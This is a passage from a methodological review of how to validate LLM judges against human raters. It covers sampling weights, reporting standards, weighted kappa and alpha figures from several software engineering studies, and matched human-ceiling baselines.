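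The judge labeled 94.8% of the full set of 16,822 responses harmful, while the weighted human labels implied that only 82.5% were (interval 69–93%). By the human standard, then, about 17.5% of responses were harmless, but the judge labeled only 5.2% harmless. Even if all of those harmless labels were correct, its specificity was at most 30%. The interval is wide enough that the true specificity could be much higher, but the 84% from the sample is weak evidence of how the judge treated harmless responses as a whole.

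If researchers sample the issues scored 4 and the issues scored 5 separately, they need to weight precision too. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), an audit that looked for people who appear in both the training and test photographs of face-recognition systems, sampled six bands of suspected matches separately and weighted the results. The researchers labelled 10 cases from each band, then 20 more from each of the two bands nearest the cut-off, where they expected the most mistakes. The weights kept these extra hard cases from lowering the overall figure.

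Weighting doesn't remove uncertainty, which can be large for recall. In the example with 300 high-scored issues, each percentage point of error in the low group represents 29 good issues. If the precision of the low group could be anywhere from 83% to 93%, recall could be anywhere from about 35% to 56%. Researchers who care about recall should therefore use a larger share of their labels on the bigger group.

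### What to report beside precision

In its guidance on medical tests, the FDA asks for the full two-by-two table, a description of the comparison method, and agreement figures in both directions with their confidence intervals. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, has a similar checklist for LLM judges. It includes the size and design of the labelled set, sensitivity and specificity with intervals, and a statement of which kinds of randomness the intervals cover. For a check that starts from high-scored and low-scored items, a reader needs:

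- **The counts for each criterion and group.** "Scope: 4 of 5 high-scored and 4 of 5 low-scored" lets a reader judge a criterion that the pooled figure hides.
- **The size of both groups in the whole collection.** Without it, nobody can turn precision into recall.
- **How the researchers chose the items.** This includes whether they drew at random and how many items came from each score, since clear cases raise precision.
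- **Whether the split was forced.** If it was, the figure describes the order of the items, chance level depends on the size of the places, and recall is out of reach.
- **The result before and after any relabelling.** A reader also needs the rule for choosing which labels to redo.
- **An interval based on the right number of judgements.** In a forced split with equal groups, that is at most half the number of labelled items.
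- **Weighted recall and specificity, if labelling was free.** A later correction of the study's results for scoring errors needs them as well.

"Agreement with one labeller" would be a more accurate name for Sayagh's 88.75% than "precision". The FDA reserves "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with the best available method of establishing the truth. For comparisons with any other method, it prefers "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", because two tests "could agree and both be wrong". One person's opinion of whether an issue is well scoped is not the best available method.

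## Agreement across the whole scale in software engineering studies

Sayagh's 88.75% is the share of issues that a person and an LLM scorer put on the same side of a cut-off. In some other software engineering studies, people scored items on the same scale as the model, so researchers can see how far apart the two scores are and which is higher.

Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) did this for developers' requests to ChatGPT in *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (hereafter "the prompt-quality study"). They collected 265 pull requests in which developers had shared a link to a ChatGPT conversation, and examined whether prompt quality was related to what happened to the code. The rubric has three criteria, each scored from 0 to 2.

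| Criterion | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Neither of the items under 2 | One of them | The place to change, and evidence such as code or an error message |
| Specificity | Vague request | Scope or constraints incomplete | Goal, scope and constraints all stated |
| Verification | No way to check the answer | Expected behavior implied | A concrete test or rule for checking the answer |

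This rubric defines every score for every criterion, whereas Sayagh's prompt used the same six words throughout. Some cases are still borderline. One developer asked for "a regex to match ULID format", a search pattern that recognizes a type of identifier. The request got a 1 on all three criteria. For Verification, a strict reader might give it a 0 because it includes no test, while a generous reader might give it a 2 because anyone can check the pattern against the published format.

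To validate ChatGPT as a scorer, the researchers drew 80 prompts, about 30% from each of four groups defined by what had happened in the pull request. Two PhD-level researchers scored all 80 independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a senior colleague settled any that remained. All three worked without seeing ChatGPT's scores, so unlike in Sayagh's second round, a disagreement with the model couldn't prompt anyone to change a label.

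### A model that scored Context too low

Sserunjogi and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Because the formula squares the differences, a 0 against a 2 counts four times as much as a 0 against a 1. The researchers also reported the average difference both with and without its sign. With 80 prompts, those two averages give the total number of points by which the model scored too low and the total by which it scored too high.

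| | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weighted kappa** | 0.526 | 0.431 | 0.316 |
| **Average size of difference** | 0.475 | 0.325 | 0.338 |
| **Average direction** | −0.450 | −0.200 | −0.037 |
| **Points too low, in total** | 37 | 21 | 15 |
| **Points too high, in total** | 1 | 5 | 12 |

Context has the highest kappa, which alone would have made it look like the safest criterion to automate, but almost all of the model's errors on it were in the same direction. Sserunjogi and colleagues suggest that the model required more explicit evidence than people did before giving a high score. A forced split would probably have missed this pattern.

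The errors for Verification nearly cancelled out and were about as large as those for Specificity, but kappa was lower, probably because the Verification scores varied little. Low variation lowers kappa just as it lowers alpha. The mean and standard deviation reported for the final dataset imply that about half the prompts got a 1 for Verification and nearly all the rest got a 0. Scoring this criterion mostly meant deciding whether the prompt implied a way to check the answer or gave none, which is probably the vaguest distinction in the rubric.

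### When the annotators disagreed

The two annotators often disagreed. Before discussion, their weighted kappa across the four groups of pull requests ranged from −0.059 to 0.563 for Context, from −0.573 to 0.440 for Specificity, and from −0.043 to 0.467 for Verification. A negative kappa means they agreed less than expected by chance. The share of identical scores ranged from 23.1% to 91.7%.

With groups this small, a kappa near zero can mean very different things. The 91.7% agreement can only come from the group of 24 prompts, where the annotators agreed on 22. In the same group, kappa for Verification was −0.043. Both figures would result if the annotators used the same score for every prompt except one each, and those exceptions were different prompts. If they had picked the same exception and given it the same score, kappa would have been 1. The 23.1% agreement can only be 3 out of 13,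 so on one criterion the annotators gave different scores to ten of the 13 prompts from closed pull requests.

The table shows the model's agreement with the final human labels in each group. Bold marks the combinations that Sserunjogi and colleagues decided to leave to the model.

| What happened in the pull request | Prompts | Context | Specificity | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers used ChatGPT's code | 27 | 0.427 | 0.053 | 0.073 |
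| Developers did not use its code | 16 | 0.308 | 0.282 | **0.667** |
| ChatGPT wrote no code | 24 | 0.621 | **0.438** | −0.075 |
| Closed without merging | 13 | 0.544 | **0.581** | −0.020 |

They used a kappa of 0.40 as a rough benchmark. Six of the twelve combinations reach it, but three of those are for Context, which they had people score because the model's scores were too low. The model therefore supplied at most 176 of the 795 scores in the final dataset.

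The policy is cautious overall. The samples are large enough to show that the model shouldn't score everything, but too small to justify the three exceptions. Quadratic weighted kappa behaves like a correlation, so the usual correlation formula gives a rough 95% interval. This interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.86 for Specificity in closed pull requests, and from about 0.04 to 0.72 and 0.26 to 0.87 for the other two exceptions. All three could easily be below 0.40. Choosing the best results from twelve small samples also makes it likely that some of them were high by chance. Sserunjogi and colleagues acknowledge part of this, and call the group figures indicative rather than precise.

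Specificity in closed pull requests is the weakest exception. The model's kappa with the final labels was 0.581, but the annotators' kappa with each other was −0.573. This is probably also the case where they agreed on only three of the 13 prompts. If so, the other ten reference labels came from discussion or adjudication. Those labels may be good, but 13 prompts are too few to establish that another pair of annotators would have reached them.

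Another drawback of the policy is that it makes the choice of scorer depend on the outcome. The model scored Specificity where ChatGPT had written no code, and people scored it where ChatGPT had written some. One of the study's main results is that these groups differ in Specificity. Since the model's Specificity scores were 0.2 points lower than people's on average, part of that difference may come from who did the scoring. Using people for both groups would have avoided this.

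Having only people score a criterion doesn't make the scores reliable either. The annotators' kappa for Context in closed pull requests was slightly below zero, and the paper doesn't state how many people scored the prompts outside the sample of 80.

### Five questions behind one score

Xu, Wang and Tan (2026), in *ES-Trace*, found much better agreement on a longer scale. They audited what the publishers of 26 code-writing models disclose about 20 ethical aspects of development, such as workers' wages and carbon emissions. An LLM, Gemma 4 31B, read the model's documentation and answered five yes-or-no questions about each document and aspect:

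1. Does the document mention the aspect at all?
2. Does it go beyond asserting that the aspect exists or was considered?
3. Does it name a specific object, process or party?
4. Could an outsider identify that object, process or party?
5. Does it give something verifiable, such as a link or a figure?

The score is the number of yes answers before the first no. A document that only mentions fair wages gets a 1, while a technical report that lists a model's emissions as 69.78 tonnes gets a 5. For every yes, the LLM had to supply a supporting passage, and a program checked that the passage appeared in the source text.

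Xu and colleagues sampled 230 pairs of documents and aspects, spread across document types and score bands. Two of them independently scored 80 of the pairs without seeing the LLM's output, then divided the other 150 between them. On the shared 80, they gave the same score 79% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.87. The LLM matched a person 69% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. Across all 230 pairs, weighted to reflect the full collection, the LLM matched the human score 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

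Xu and colleagues note that the difference between the two kappas on the shared pairs was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval ran from −0.19 to 0.02, so the LLM may agree with people about as well as they agree with each other, or noticeably less. The researchers also had the LLM score the 230 pairs twice more, and every reply they received repeated the original score. The LLM's disagreements with people were therefore not random, and a majority vote over repeated runs would not remove them.

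They also point out that the people answered the same five questions as the LLM, so the check tests how consistently people and the LLM apply the questions. It can't show whether the questions are a good measure of disclosure.

### Nine model verdicts and two people

*SLR-Eval* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in design proposals for large open-source projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. The researchers turned the objections and solutions from the original expert discussions into 1,726 yes-or-no criteria. A criterion might require the agent to notice an unclear timeout. Three LLM judges each check every criterion three times, and the final score is the median of the nine verdicts.

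The researchers first measured how well the nine verdicts agreed. Across 39,698 decisions about whether an agent had met a criterion, pairs of verdicts matched 94.1% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.836. All nine matched on 85.8% of the decisions.

Two people then independently labeled 852 of these decisions without seeing the verdicts or the agents' names. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the decisions (kappa 0.75). A single LLM verdict matched a person's label on 89.9% on average (kappa 0.74). The majority vote of the nine verdicts matched one person's labels on 92.4% and the other's on 89.7%.

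The comparison also showed that the LLM panel was stricter than people. The panel judged 22.4% of the criteria met, while the two people judged 27.7% and 32.3% met. The reported counts imply that the panel refused credit in 32 of the 211 cases where both people gave it, and in all 552 cases where both people refused it. The LLM judges nearly always agreed with each other when they were stricter than the people, and *SLR-Eval* warns that separate runs can share a model's errors.

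### Why agreement was higher in two of the studies

| Study | Scale | Items labelled by two people | Kappa between people | Kappa between LLM and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt quality | 0–2 | 80 | −0.573 to 0.563, by group | 0.316 to 0.526, by criterion |
| *ES-Trace* | 0–5 | 80 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| *SLR-Eval* | Yes or no | 852 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Part of the gap comes from how kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the prompt-quality study, the total difference for Specificity was 26 points, so the model must have matched the human label on at least 54 of the 80 prompts, or 68%. In *ES-Trace*, the LLM matched a person on 69% of the shared pairs, but kappa was nearly twice as high. Matching by chance is harder with six scores than with three. The *ES-Trace* scores probably also varied more, since about two-thirds of the final Specificity scores in the prompt-quality study were a 1.

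More concrete criteria probably helped too. People can usually point to a link or a figure in a document, but they have to infer whether a prompt implies some expected behavior. *SLR-Eval* also required each criterion to cover a single point and state which near misses earn no credit. Before the criteria were used, two people reviewed 1,709 drafts, and the researchers changed or removed 24% of them.

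Another possible reason is that the annotators made binary decisions. To choose between a 3 and a 4 in *ES-Trace*, an annotator only has to decide whether an outsider could identify the thing described. But binary decisions alone aren't enough, as the older study of software requirements described below shows.

Easier items may also explain some of it, since kappa doesn't correct for how easy items are. In *ES-Trace*, more than half of the model-aspect combinations scored 0 when the audit covered only the models' main documentation pages. People are unlikely to disagree about wages when a page never mentions them. In *SLR-Eval*, both people refused credit in 65% of the cases, many of which may have been obvious.

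These three studies can't show which explanation matters most, because they differ in items, models, annotators and rubrics. A direct test would have the same people score the same GitHub issues twice, once with a single 0–5 scale and once with a short list of yes-or-no questions.

### Two studies from 2024

In 2024, Lubos and colleagues gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, a short project description and asked it yes-or-no questions about whether a software requirement had a certain quality, such as being feasible, necessary or unambiguous. Baltes and colleagues report that the answers agreed moderately with experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. In a more favorable description of the same study, He and colleagues note that the model identified most quality flaws. Both descriptions can be true, since a model that flags too many requirements as flawed will catch most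 of the flawed ones and still disagree with experts about the sound ones.

The question "Is this requirement feasible?" is binary, but answering it takes knowledge of the project and a standard for feasibility. The five *ES-Trace* questions can be answered from the text alone.

Also in 2024, Ahmed and colleagues asked when an LLM could replace a human annotator in software engineering research. They tested six models on ten tasks and found that models agreed more with people on tasks where the models agreed more with each other, and did poorly where people often disagreed. They therefore suggested first checking that models agree with each other on a task (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.5), then using a model's confidence to choose which items it could label alone.

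Baltes and colleagues object that agreement of 0.5 is well below what researchers normally accept between people. They add that models agreed with each other more than people did on some of the tasks, while agreement between models and people was low on others. Models may share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. The strict panel in *SLR-Eval* is a mild example of this.

The newer studies kept the idea of comparing LLM–human agreement with human–human agreement on the same items, for which Xu and colleagues cite Ahmed and colleagues. But none of the three newer studies uses agreement between models to decide whether to trust them. Sserunjogi and colleagues also made that decision for each criterion instead of for whole tasks, and reported the direction of the errors. *SLR-Eval* used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash as judges, all far more capable than Llama 2, so the higher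 agreement can't be due only to better validation methods.

### What the guidelines and the review ask for

Baltes and colleagues require researchers who replace human judgement with an LLM to define what they are measuring, share any instruments they designed to measure it, and explain why the replacement is justified. They also recommend checking a sample against human experts, even if several models agree with each other.

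For subjective qualities, the guidelines recommend a panel of experts and describe one way to prepare it. Two or three experts judge a first batch together and write down rules for their decisions. They judge the next batch separately, measure their agreement with alpha, discuss the differences and update the rules. Once alpha has stayed above 0.8 for two or three batches, one person can continue alone. Under the guidelines, a single judge from the start is appropriate only when the judgement involves widely accepted theories and little conflict over values, as in tagging method names that contain abbreviations.

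The guidelines also repeat Krippendorff's thresholds for alpha. Researchers should discard data with an alpha below 0.667 and draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.8. Weighted kappa is a different measure, but applying the same thresholds to it shows roughly how strict they are. The annotators' agreement would pass in *ES-Trace*, support only tentative conclusions in *SLR-Eval*, and fail in every group of the prompt-quality study.

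He and colleagues reviewed 42 studies and mainly criticized the human labels. Validation sets often contain only a few hundred items, which may help explain why some findings contradict each other. For example, one study found that older text-similarity measures matched human opinion of code summaries better than LLM judges did, and another found the opposite. Researchers also tend to reduce several opinions to one "gold" label, and often force raters to choose a single option when more than one would be reasonable.

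He and colleagues doubt that the usual agreement measures suit LLMs at all. Krippendorff's alpha treats raters as interchangeable, and such measures were designed for the random errors of people rather than the consistent errors of a model. For example, the kappa of 0.526 for the Context scores in the prompt-quality study does not show that nearly all the errors went in one direction. The review recommends reporting results separately for items where people agree and items where they don't, which requires at least two human labels per item.

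### The case for sorting into high and low

Sayagh's check meets some of these demands, since he published his criteria and compared a sample with blind human labels. His 320 judgements also exceed the 100 comparisons that Baltes and colleagues say are common in related fields, but he had only ten for each criterion.

The main shortfall is in the human labels. Judging whether an issue is well scoped is much more subjective than judging whether a name contains an abbreviation, yet Sayagh mentions no second labeller. He did a second round of sorting in response to disagreement with the LLM, whereas experts who follow the guidelines revise their rules because they disagree with one another. It would be unfair to say he broke established rules, since the guidelines were still under revision in June 2026, half a year after his study appeared.

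There are also good reasons to use only two groups. Sayagh thought exact scores were too hard to assign by hand, and the other studies support him. The annotators in *ES-Trace* had five explicit questions and still gave different scores to 21% of the pairs. In the prompt-quality study, people struggled with a scale of only three points. If two people can't agree on scores, a model's disagreement with one of them isn't strong evidence against the model.

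Exact agreement can even favor the wrong scorer. Suppose ten issues are split into a high group, scored 4 or above, and a low group. One scorer gives a 4 to four issues that deserve a 3, and another gives a 3 to four issues that deserve a 0. Each scores the other six correctly. The first scorer is closer to the deserved scores but puts four issues in the wrong group, while the second puts all ten in the right group. Sayagh compares merge rates between high-scored and low-scored issues, so the second scorer suits his purpose better.

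This supports using two groups, but not the forced split or relying on one labeller. It also doesn't support statements about exact scores, such as the finding that 92.8% of issues got a 0 for performance awareness.

Researchers can split full human scores into high and low groups at any cut-off, but they can't recover those scores if people only label items high or low. Collecting full scores need not take much more work. Xu and colleagues assigned 310 human scores in total, ten fewer than the judgements in Sayagh's first round, though each score could take up to five answers. For a GitHub issue, two people could answer a few questions about scope, such as whether it has a single goal and whether one change could achieve it. Researchers could then report agreement on each question and on the final grouping, and check whether the model tends to give high or low scores.

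## Judging the scorer when human raters disagree

In the prompt-quality study, two annotators sometimes agreed less than they would have by chance. Some criteria depend on the reader, so annotators can disagree without either being wrong. Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Code Readability Assessment*, show a few lines of Java that some developers rated 5 out of 5 for readability and others 1. They suspect that some raters liked how short the code was, while others minded the missing indentation and the vague names.

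When raters disagree, researchers usually combine their ratings into a single label by taking the mean or median. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 73 people with a software engineering background compared pairs of Python snippets, with three people rating each pair. One pair showed the same function with few comments and with many. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer few) to 5 (strongly prefer many), the ratings were 5, 1 and 1. The median of 1 suggests that programmers prefer few comments, but one of the three strongly preferred many. A fourth rating of 5 would have raised the median to 3, which slightly favors many comments.

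Some disagreement arises because raters are inconsistent with themselves. Vitale and colleagues found that about 32% of the ratings in one readability dataset and 23% in another might contradict other ratings by the same person. Taking a median removes much of that noise, but it doesn't remove differences in taste. Models that gave each snippet one of three labels matched an individual developer's label only 64% of the time in one dataset and 47% in the other, which was close to the maximum possible with a single label per snippet.

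When human raters disagree, a person would also fall short of perfect agreement with the panel's label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that we can't tell whether an LLM's score is good or poor without knowing how far short a person would fall. The human ceiling is the agreement a person would reach in the LLM's place. Despite the name, an LLM could in principle exceed it.

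### Three benchmarks, sorted by disagreement

In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured the human ceiling for three software engineering tasks. They reused human ratings and LLM scores published in earlier studies, with the LLM scores coming from the best-performing judge in each study.

- **Code summaries.** Three people rated each of 1,163 short descriptions of Java or Python code for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
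- **Commit messages.** Six people rated 400 messages on how well they captured what had changed ("What") and why ("Why"). The judge was GPT-4.
- **Code snippets.** Nine computer science students rated 124 Java methods for readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

He and colleagues then grouped the items by how far the raters agreed. They counted a summary as contested if all three scores differed, a commit message if its highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, and a snippet if fewer than three of the nine raters gave the median score.

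| | High consensus | Partial | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, by criterion and language | 30–64% | 33–60% | 3–12% |
| Commit messages, What | 8.5% | 46.5% | 45% |
| Commit messages, Why | 21% | 29% | 50% |
| Code snippets, readability | 48% | 45% | 7% |

The shares aren't comparable between tasks. Six raters are more likely than three to include two whose scores are two points apart. Raters seem to agree fairly well on readability only because its rule was lenient. It counted an item as high consensus if five of the nine raters gave the median score. Krippendorff's alpha among the nine was 0.23, the lowest of any criterion. The groups still matter within each task, because an overall figure mixes clear items with disputed ones, as it did for Google's patches.

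### One person is a harder target than the median of several

The commit messages come from *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models* (2025), which compared four LLMs with six human raters. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the average human rating about as strongly as two people's ratings correlated with each other. According to He and colleagues, the original researchers took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed comparably to a person.

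But the comparison favors GPT-4, because the average of six ratings is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore an easier target.

Suppose five people rate a snippet's readability 2, 3, 3, 3 and 5, and an LLM gives it a 4. The median is 3, so the LLM is 1 point off. The ten pairs of people differ by 1.2 points on average, so the LLM seems to agree with people better than they agree with each other.

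The matched baseline compares each person's label with the median of the other four people's labels, so that people and the scorer are judged against the same kind of target.

| Held-out rating | Median of the other four | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 (three people) | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |

The average difference is 0.6 points for the five people and 1 point for the LLM, so the LLM is now further off than a typical person. For every item and every rater, He and colleagues make the same comparison, but they calculate alpha instead of an average difference.

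They also use a comparison without a median, with the LLM as one more rater. In the example, the LLM differs from the five individuals by 1.2 points on average, the same as the average difference between people. The two fair comparisons can give different results, but neither gives the LLM the lead it had in the unfair one.

Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) met the same problem in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* when they checked LLM judges of chatbot advice. Three people rated each of 198 answers. On how technical the language was, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.569 with the average human rating, while the correlation between pairs of people was 0.342. On helpfulness, the correlations were 0.431 and 0.148. The researchers suggest that the judges' correlations were probably higher because the human ratings were averaged.

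Averaging the human ratings accounts for about half of the judge's lead on technical language and about a quarter of its lead on helpfulness. If two people's ratings have a correlation of *r*, one more person like them should have a correlation of about *r* × √(3 / (1 + 2*r*)) with the average of three others. That gives a fairer baseline of 0.46 for technical language and 0.23 for helpfulness.

### The judges' leads under a matched baseline

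The software engineering judges did not clear it. All figures in this table are alphas over the whole benchmark.

| | Judge with median | People with each other | Held-out person with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content adequacy, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Content adequacy, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Fluency, Java | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
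| Fluency, Python | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Commit messages, What | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, Why | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

Even in the unfair comparison, the judge was behind in seven of the nine rows. It led only on Why and readability, and it has neither lead in the last column.

For readability, a held-out person reaches 0.40, so Mistral Large's 0.28 against 0.23 isn't evidence that it is a better rater than a person. The data don't show that it is worse either, because the difference between 0.28 and 0.40 isn't statistically significant with only 124 snippets. The evidence that the judge is worse is firmer for the other eight rows. When He and colleagues treated it as one more rater, it agreed with individuals significantly less than they agreed with each other.

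GPT-4's apparent lead over human raters was larger on the 200 commit messages whose Why scores were contested. Its agreement with the median rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. Compared with a held-out person's 0.57, GPT-4's lead shrinks from 0.24 to 0.06 and is no longer significant. When GPT-4 was treated as one more rater, it kept a small but significant lead of 0.07.

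### Why contested items make any outsider look good

Contested items aren't a fair test, even with a matched baseline. They were selected because these particular raters disagreed about them, so the raters' agreement is bound to be low, while the judge's scores played no part in the selection.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a labeller answering at random can seem to rival human judgement on a set with many disputed items. When two people give an item different labels, their agreement on that item is zero, so a random third label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

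He and colleagues tested whether the selection of contested summaries could explain GPT-4-turbo's lead over human raters on them. Its agreement with the median for content adequacy was 0.43 higher than a held-out person's, in both Java and Python. As a control, they put each of the three human raters in the judge's place in turn and used disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries were contested. On average, the human judge led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. Scored in the same way, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

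The method gives a lead to whichever rater is not used to select the contested summaries, so a lead does not show that the rater is better than the other two. A person's lead was also larger than the model's. There were few contested summaries, with 23 in Java and 68 in Python.

With six raters, a study can better separate selection from measurement. He et al. used three people's ratings to decide which commit messages were contested, and only the other three people's ratings for the comparison. GPT-4's lead on contested Why messages averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways to choose the first three raters.

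Selecting only items that everyone rated the same puts the judge at a disadvantage, because human agreement on them is perfect by definition and the judge cannot exceed it. This complicates one of the conclusions of Elangovan and colleagues, who tested Claude 3 Sonnet on whether one sentence follows from another, with five human labels per item.

| Items | People with each other | Judge with majority |
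|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Unanimous (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Most disputed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

They argue that the judge seems to do as well as human raters only because of the items the raters disagreed on, and that its real weakness appears on the items where the raters were unanimous. But part of the gap on the unanimous items comes from how the researchers selected them.

Some of that gap remained in He and colleagues' data under a fairer test, which left the held-out person's own rating out of the grouping. Human agreement on high-consensus commit messages fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for What and 0.76 for Why, but GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both. For readability, the same change cut Mistral Large's shortfall on high-consensus snippets from 0.27 to 0.13, and the difference was no longer significant.

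### Newer models and teams of agents

The original judges are old models, so He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They added two methods that combine several judgements, which they both run on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. In CodeVisionary, several agents write separate reports and then negotiate a score. SE-Jury scores each item with several strategies and merges the results. The table shows four of the nine comparisons.

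| | Conciseness, Java | What | Why | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |
| **Held-out person** | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

None of the five newer judges beat the original judge in more than four of the nine comparisons. The three stronger models were better on What but worse on Why and readability. CodeVisionary roughly matched a held-out human rater on conciseness in both languages and scored higher than the held-out rater on readability. The readability lead became significant in a check that compared both with the same eight raters. On fluency, however, CodeVisionary's alphas were only 0.02 and 0.09. SE-Jury did well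 on readability but badly on conciseness and Why.

These results don't mean that progress in LLMs has stopped helping. He and colleagues kept the original prompts, and the original judges had an advantage because the earlier researchers had picked them as the best on these same items. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently a point stricter than people, even if it ranks the items correctly. The comparison didn't include newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which served as judges in *SLR-Eval*. In practice, a stronger model needs a new check for each criterion.

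### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Separate results for each consensus group make it hard to rank many judges. For that purpose, He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), on which random scoring gets 0 and people get 1. It uses three average distances for each item:

- *C* is the distance between pairs of human ratings.
- *D* is the distance between the judge's score and the human ratings.
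- *R* is the expected distance between a random score and the human ratings. The random scorer uses each score as often as people do across the benchmark.

HCA = Σ *w* (*R* − *D*) / Σ *w* (*R* − *C*), where *w* = max(0, *R* − *C*)

The weight *w* is large when people agree much better than random scoring would, and zero when they agree no better than that. Suppose all five scores are equally common in a benchmark, and three people rate an item 4, 4 and 3. Then *C* is 0.67 and *R* is 1.33, so the item's weight is 0.67. If the judge gives a 4, *D* is 0.33, and this item alone would have an HCA of (1.33 − 0.33) / (1.33 − 0.67) = 1.5. An item rated 1, 3 and 5 would have a weight of zero, because the ratings are further apart than random scores would be.

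The judge's HCA of 1.5 is above the human level, but it got that value just by picking the score that two of the three people had picked. He and colleagues warn that a value above 1 means only that the judge is closer to the ratings than people are to each other. If most raters missed a flaw in the code, a judge that also misses it gets a higher HCA than one that finds it.

HCA also gives disputed items little weight by design. Contested Why messages make up half of that benchmark but only 17% of the weight. Nor can HCA distinguish judges when human raters barely beat random scoring. For readability, CodeVisionary scored 1.13, and most of the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored a respectable 0.85 to 0.88, even though their alphas on the same snippets were below 0.2. He et al. therefore recommend reporting HCA beside the results for each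 group, with a measure of the gap between the random and human levels.

### The ceiling depends on whom you ask

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Averaged over four criteria, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with the three experts and 0.04 with the five crowdworkers.

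A crowdworker's ratings correlated on average at 0.62 with the rest of the group's, compared with 0.76 for an expert, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings as poorly as the judge's did. The experts' scores depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowdworkers' scores varied with the news article and hardly at all with the system. Narayanan couldn't determine why. The experts' agreement with each other may be somewhat inflated, because they saw each other's first ratings before giving their final ones.

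High agreement within a group of raters is not enough to make that group a suitable reference. Experienced maintainers might agree closely with each other about the scope of GitHub issues, and so might students, but the two groups might still disagree.

### Is 88.75% near the ceiling?

Sayagh calculates his 88.75% by treating his manual labels "as an oracle". One of his 32 criteria is the readability and structure of an issue. He accepts small differences between GPT-5-mini's runs because some criteria are subjective, but he makes no such allowance for the human labels.

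Suppose a second developer had sorted the same 320 items under the same conditions. If the two people had matched on 98%, the scorer's mismatch rate of 11.25% would be more than five times the second developer's. If they had matched on 89%, the scorer would agree with Sayagh about as well as the second developer did. If they had matched on 80%, the scorer would agree with him better than the second developer did, perhaps because he wrote its criteria. With only one labeller, nobody can tell which of these would have happened, and the answer probably differs by criterion.

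The only hint of how high agreement can go comes from the seven criteria that Sayagh sorted twice. At least 20 of those 70 labels changed, so his second sorting matched his first on at most 71% of items, while it matched the scorer on 86%. This suggests a low ceiling on agreement for these criteria, but they had the most mismatches, so the ceiling may be higher for the rest.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to classify how chatbots respond when users challenge them. One expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of these without seeing the first expert's labels or the LLM's. The LLM's overall kappa with the first expert was 0.67, and the two experts' kappa was 0.58. Neither figure uses averaged labels, which could have favored the LLM, but the samples differ. Compared with the experts' 0.58, the LLM's 0.67 looks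 about as good as this labelling scheme allows, whereas it might have looked mediocre without a second labeller.

The second labels also showed that the LLM's near-human kappa hid frequent errors on clear items, those where the two experts agreed. On whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its claim, the LLM's kappa was 0.52, close to the experts' 0.54. But on the items where the experts agreed, the LLM matched them only 45% of the time. Merging the neighboring categories raised this to 85%, so most of its errors were in judging how far the chatbot had retreated from its claim.

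Two people are enough for this kind of comparison, but a matched baseline needs at least four to be much fairer than comparing people one to one. Formal tests can also check whether an LLM can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) holds out each annotator in turn and compares that person with the LLM, making some allowance for the LLM's lower cost. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators. Omar and colleagues instead replace one human label per item with the LLM's and test whether agreement drops by more than a small margin. With their default prompting, LLMs passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

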